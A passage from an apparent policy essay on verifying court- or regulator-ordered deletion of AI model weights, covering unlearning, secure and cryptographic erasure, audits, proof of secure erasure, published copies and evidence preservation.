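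The surest way to make a model unlearn data is to retrain it without that data, which for a frontier model could cost as much as the original training. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a cheaper method, in which the developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a smaller model on each, and averages the ten. If the children's messages are all in part four, the developer drops the fourth model. This removes the messages' influence completely, but ten small models may perform worse than one large one, and the method can't help a developer who has already trained a single model on everything.

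Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model no longer repeats the unwanted material. They need much less computing, but the material may still be in the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first released in 2024. When the methods were designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, rising to 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits.

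The likely reason is that these methods change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the compressed copy rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator should test the compressed copies as well as the original before accepting that the unlearning worked.

A registry should treat the result of unlearning as a new version with its own hash. The old version would still exist until the company destroyed it.

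### How a company could prove that its copies are gone

A sworn statement is the easiest proof to provide, and a manager who knowingly lies in one commits a crime. The FTC could follow up on Everalbum's statement by demanding further reports and records within ten days and by interviewing staff who agreed to talk. But a manager can swear in good faith that every copy is gone without knowing that an engineer left one in a forgotten storage account.

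A technical standard can at least ensure that the company erases the copies it does find. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. The main American guide, NIST's Special Publication 800-88, sets three levels of erasure. "Clear" prevents recovery with ordinary software, "purge" prevents recovery with laboratory methods, and "destroy" also makes the disk unusable. A certificate under this guide can name the disk, its serial number, the erasure method and the person who did the work.

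A company can't shred cloud disks that it shares with other customers, but it can use cryptographic erasure. It encrypts the weights from the start and later destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy, including backups, useless at once. If five directors hold shares of the key and any three can open the archive together, destroying three shares is enough. Cryptographic erasure fails if somebody copied the key, saved an unencrypted version, or copied the weights while the model was running.

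An auditor could use storage logs to look for copies missing from the deletion records. Suppose the logs show that Heron's company made 41 copies of the weights for its servers, backups and researchers. If the deletion records cover 39, she can ask about the other two. She can also compare the logs with records from the cloud provider, which has no obvious reason to hide a copy. But the company controls most of the logs and may have discarded the oldest, and a log won't show whether someone carried a disk out of the building.

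An inspector could search the company's storage directly. A search by hash finds exact copies, and tests on weights can find altered ones. Neither method works on encrypted files, so she would have to ask the company to explain every large file she couldn't open. She might also test the company's current products, because a service that still answers like Heron would be good evidence that someone had kept the model.

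### Filling a disk with random numbers

A cryptographic method called proof of secure erasure requires less trust in the company. Perito and Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. It works because a disk full of new data has no room for the old data.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a 2 TB disk still holds Heron's 140 GB of weights:

1. She disconnects the disk and its computer from every other machine, so that the company can't move data elsewhere and bring it back later.
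2. Her own equipment generates 2 TB of random numbers, keeps a record of them and writes them to the disk, which takes nearly three hours at 200 MB a second.
3. She asks for the numbers at 1,000 places that she picks at random, and compares them with her record.

Random numbers can't be compressed, so a computer that still held Heron would have to discard 140 GB of them, or 7% of the total. It would have a 93% chance of passing any one check, but practically no chance of passing all 1,000. Even if it held only the 35 GB quantised copy, its chance of passing them all would be about one in 46 million.

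The numbers have to be new each time, and the company mustn't learn how the inspector generated them. Otherwise the computer could recreate them whenever she asked and use the space for Heron.

The drive may also have more capacity than the company admits. Solid-state drives normally contain some spare memory to replace parts that wear out, and on this drive, 7% spare memory would be enough to store Heron. An inspector would have to know the true capacity or have the drive shredded.

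Even a perfect result applies only to the disk tested, and a copy could be on another disk in the next room, at a partner's office or in another country. The test also wipes everything else on the disk, so no company could run it across a working data centre. It would be most useful for a short list of machines that officials already know held the weights.

### Weights that the public has already copied

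All these proofs cover only copies that somebody can find, and most copies of published weights can't be found. An order to delete a published model could still require the company to destroy its own copies and ask hosting sites to remove theirs.

Hosting sites can take down the model's page, block new uploads with the same hash, and remove derivatives whose makers named the model as a parent. But someone who renames a quantised copy and leaves the parent field blank will get past all three measures unless the site also tests the weights.

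In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its Hugging Face account. Other users soon offered the same weights on the site under a different account name. Runway acted by choice. A legal order might have led Hugging Face to remove the other copies too, but not led people to delete the ones they had stored at home. There is little data on how long removed weights usually remain available, because a count of public pages would miss private copies and file-sharing networks.

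A company that expected a deletion order could even publish the weights first, so that nobody could delete every copy. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had released a model it was supposed to destroy. Legislators could settle this by forbidding publication once an investigation begins. The registry could record the release date to show whether the company had broken that rule. It could also list the sites that had stopped offering the weights and when each one stopped.

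### When a court wants the evidence kept

In May 2025 a judge gave OpenAI the opposite kind of order, telling it to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. The logs included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The company objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but it had to keep saving new logs until late September. The order covered user logs, not weights, but a court could also want a model kept as evidence.

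The Everalbum order sensibly let the company keep material it would otherwise have had to destroy if another legal duty required keeping it, including the duty to preserve evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe this material in its sworn statement and name the law or court order that required keeping it. Within 30 days after that duty ended, it had to destroy the material and swear a second statement.

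Suppose the parents of the children in Bittern's case are also suing and want an expert to test whether the model repeats their children's messages. Bittern's maker would destroy all its copies but one and tell the FTC why it had kept that one. If the lawsuit ended in June 2029, the company would have until July to delete the last copy. Until that copy is deleted, the registry entry should read "deletion postponed", with the name of the court, because "deleted" would be false and "archived" would suggest that the company was free to use the model.

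The exception covers only legal duties that already exist, and the FTC's deadline of 45 or 90 days could easily pass before someone harmed by the model discovers the loss. An order could reduce this risk by giving the public a few weeks' notice, so people with possible claims could ask a court to save a copy.

A court could also choose storage from the start. American copyright law allows "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues that if a court has already banned a company from using a model, destroying the model does little more than make the loss permanent. Storage would let the company use the model again if the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to a licence. Storage suits a dispute over money, but less so one over children's messages, which the parents may want deleted. Either way, an escrow agent should hold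 the stored copy, so that the parents or copyright owners don't have to trust the company not to use it.
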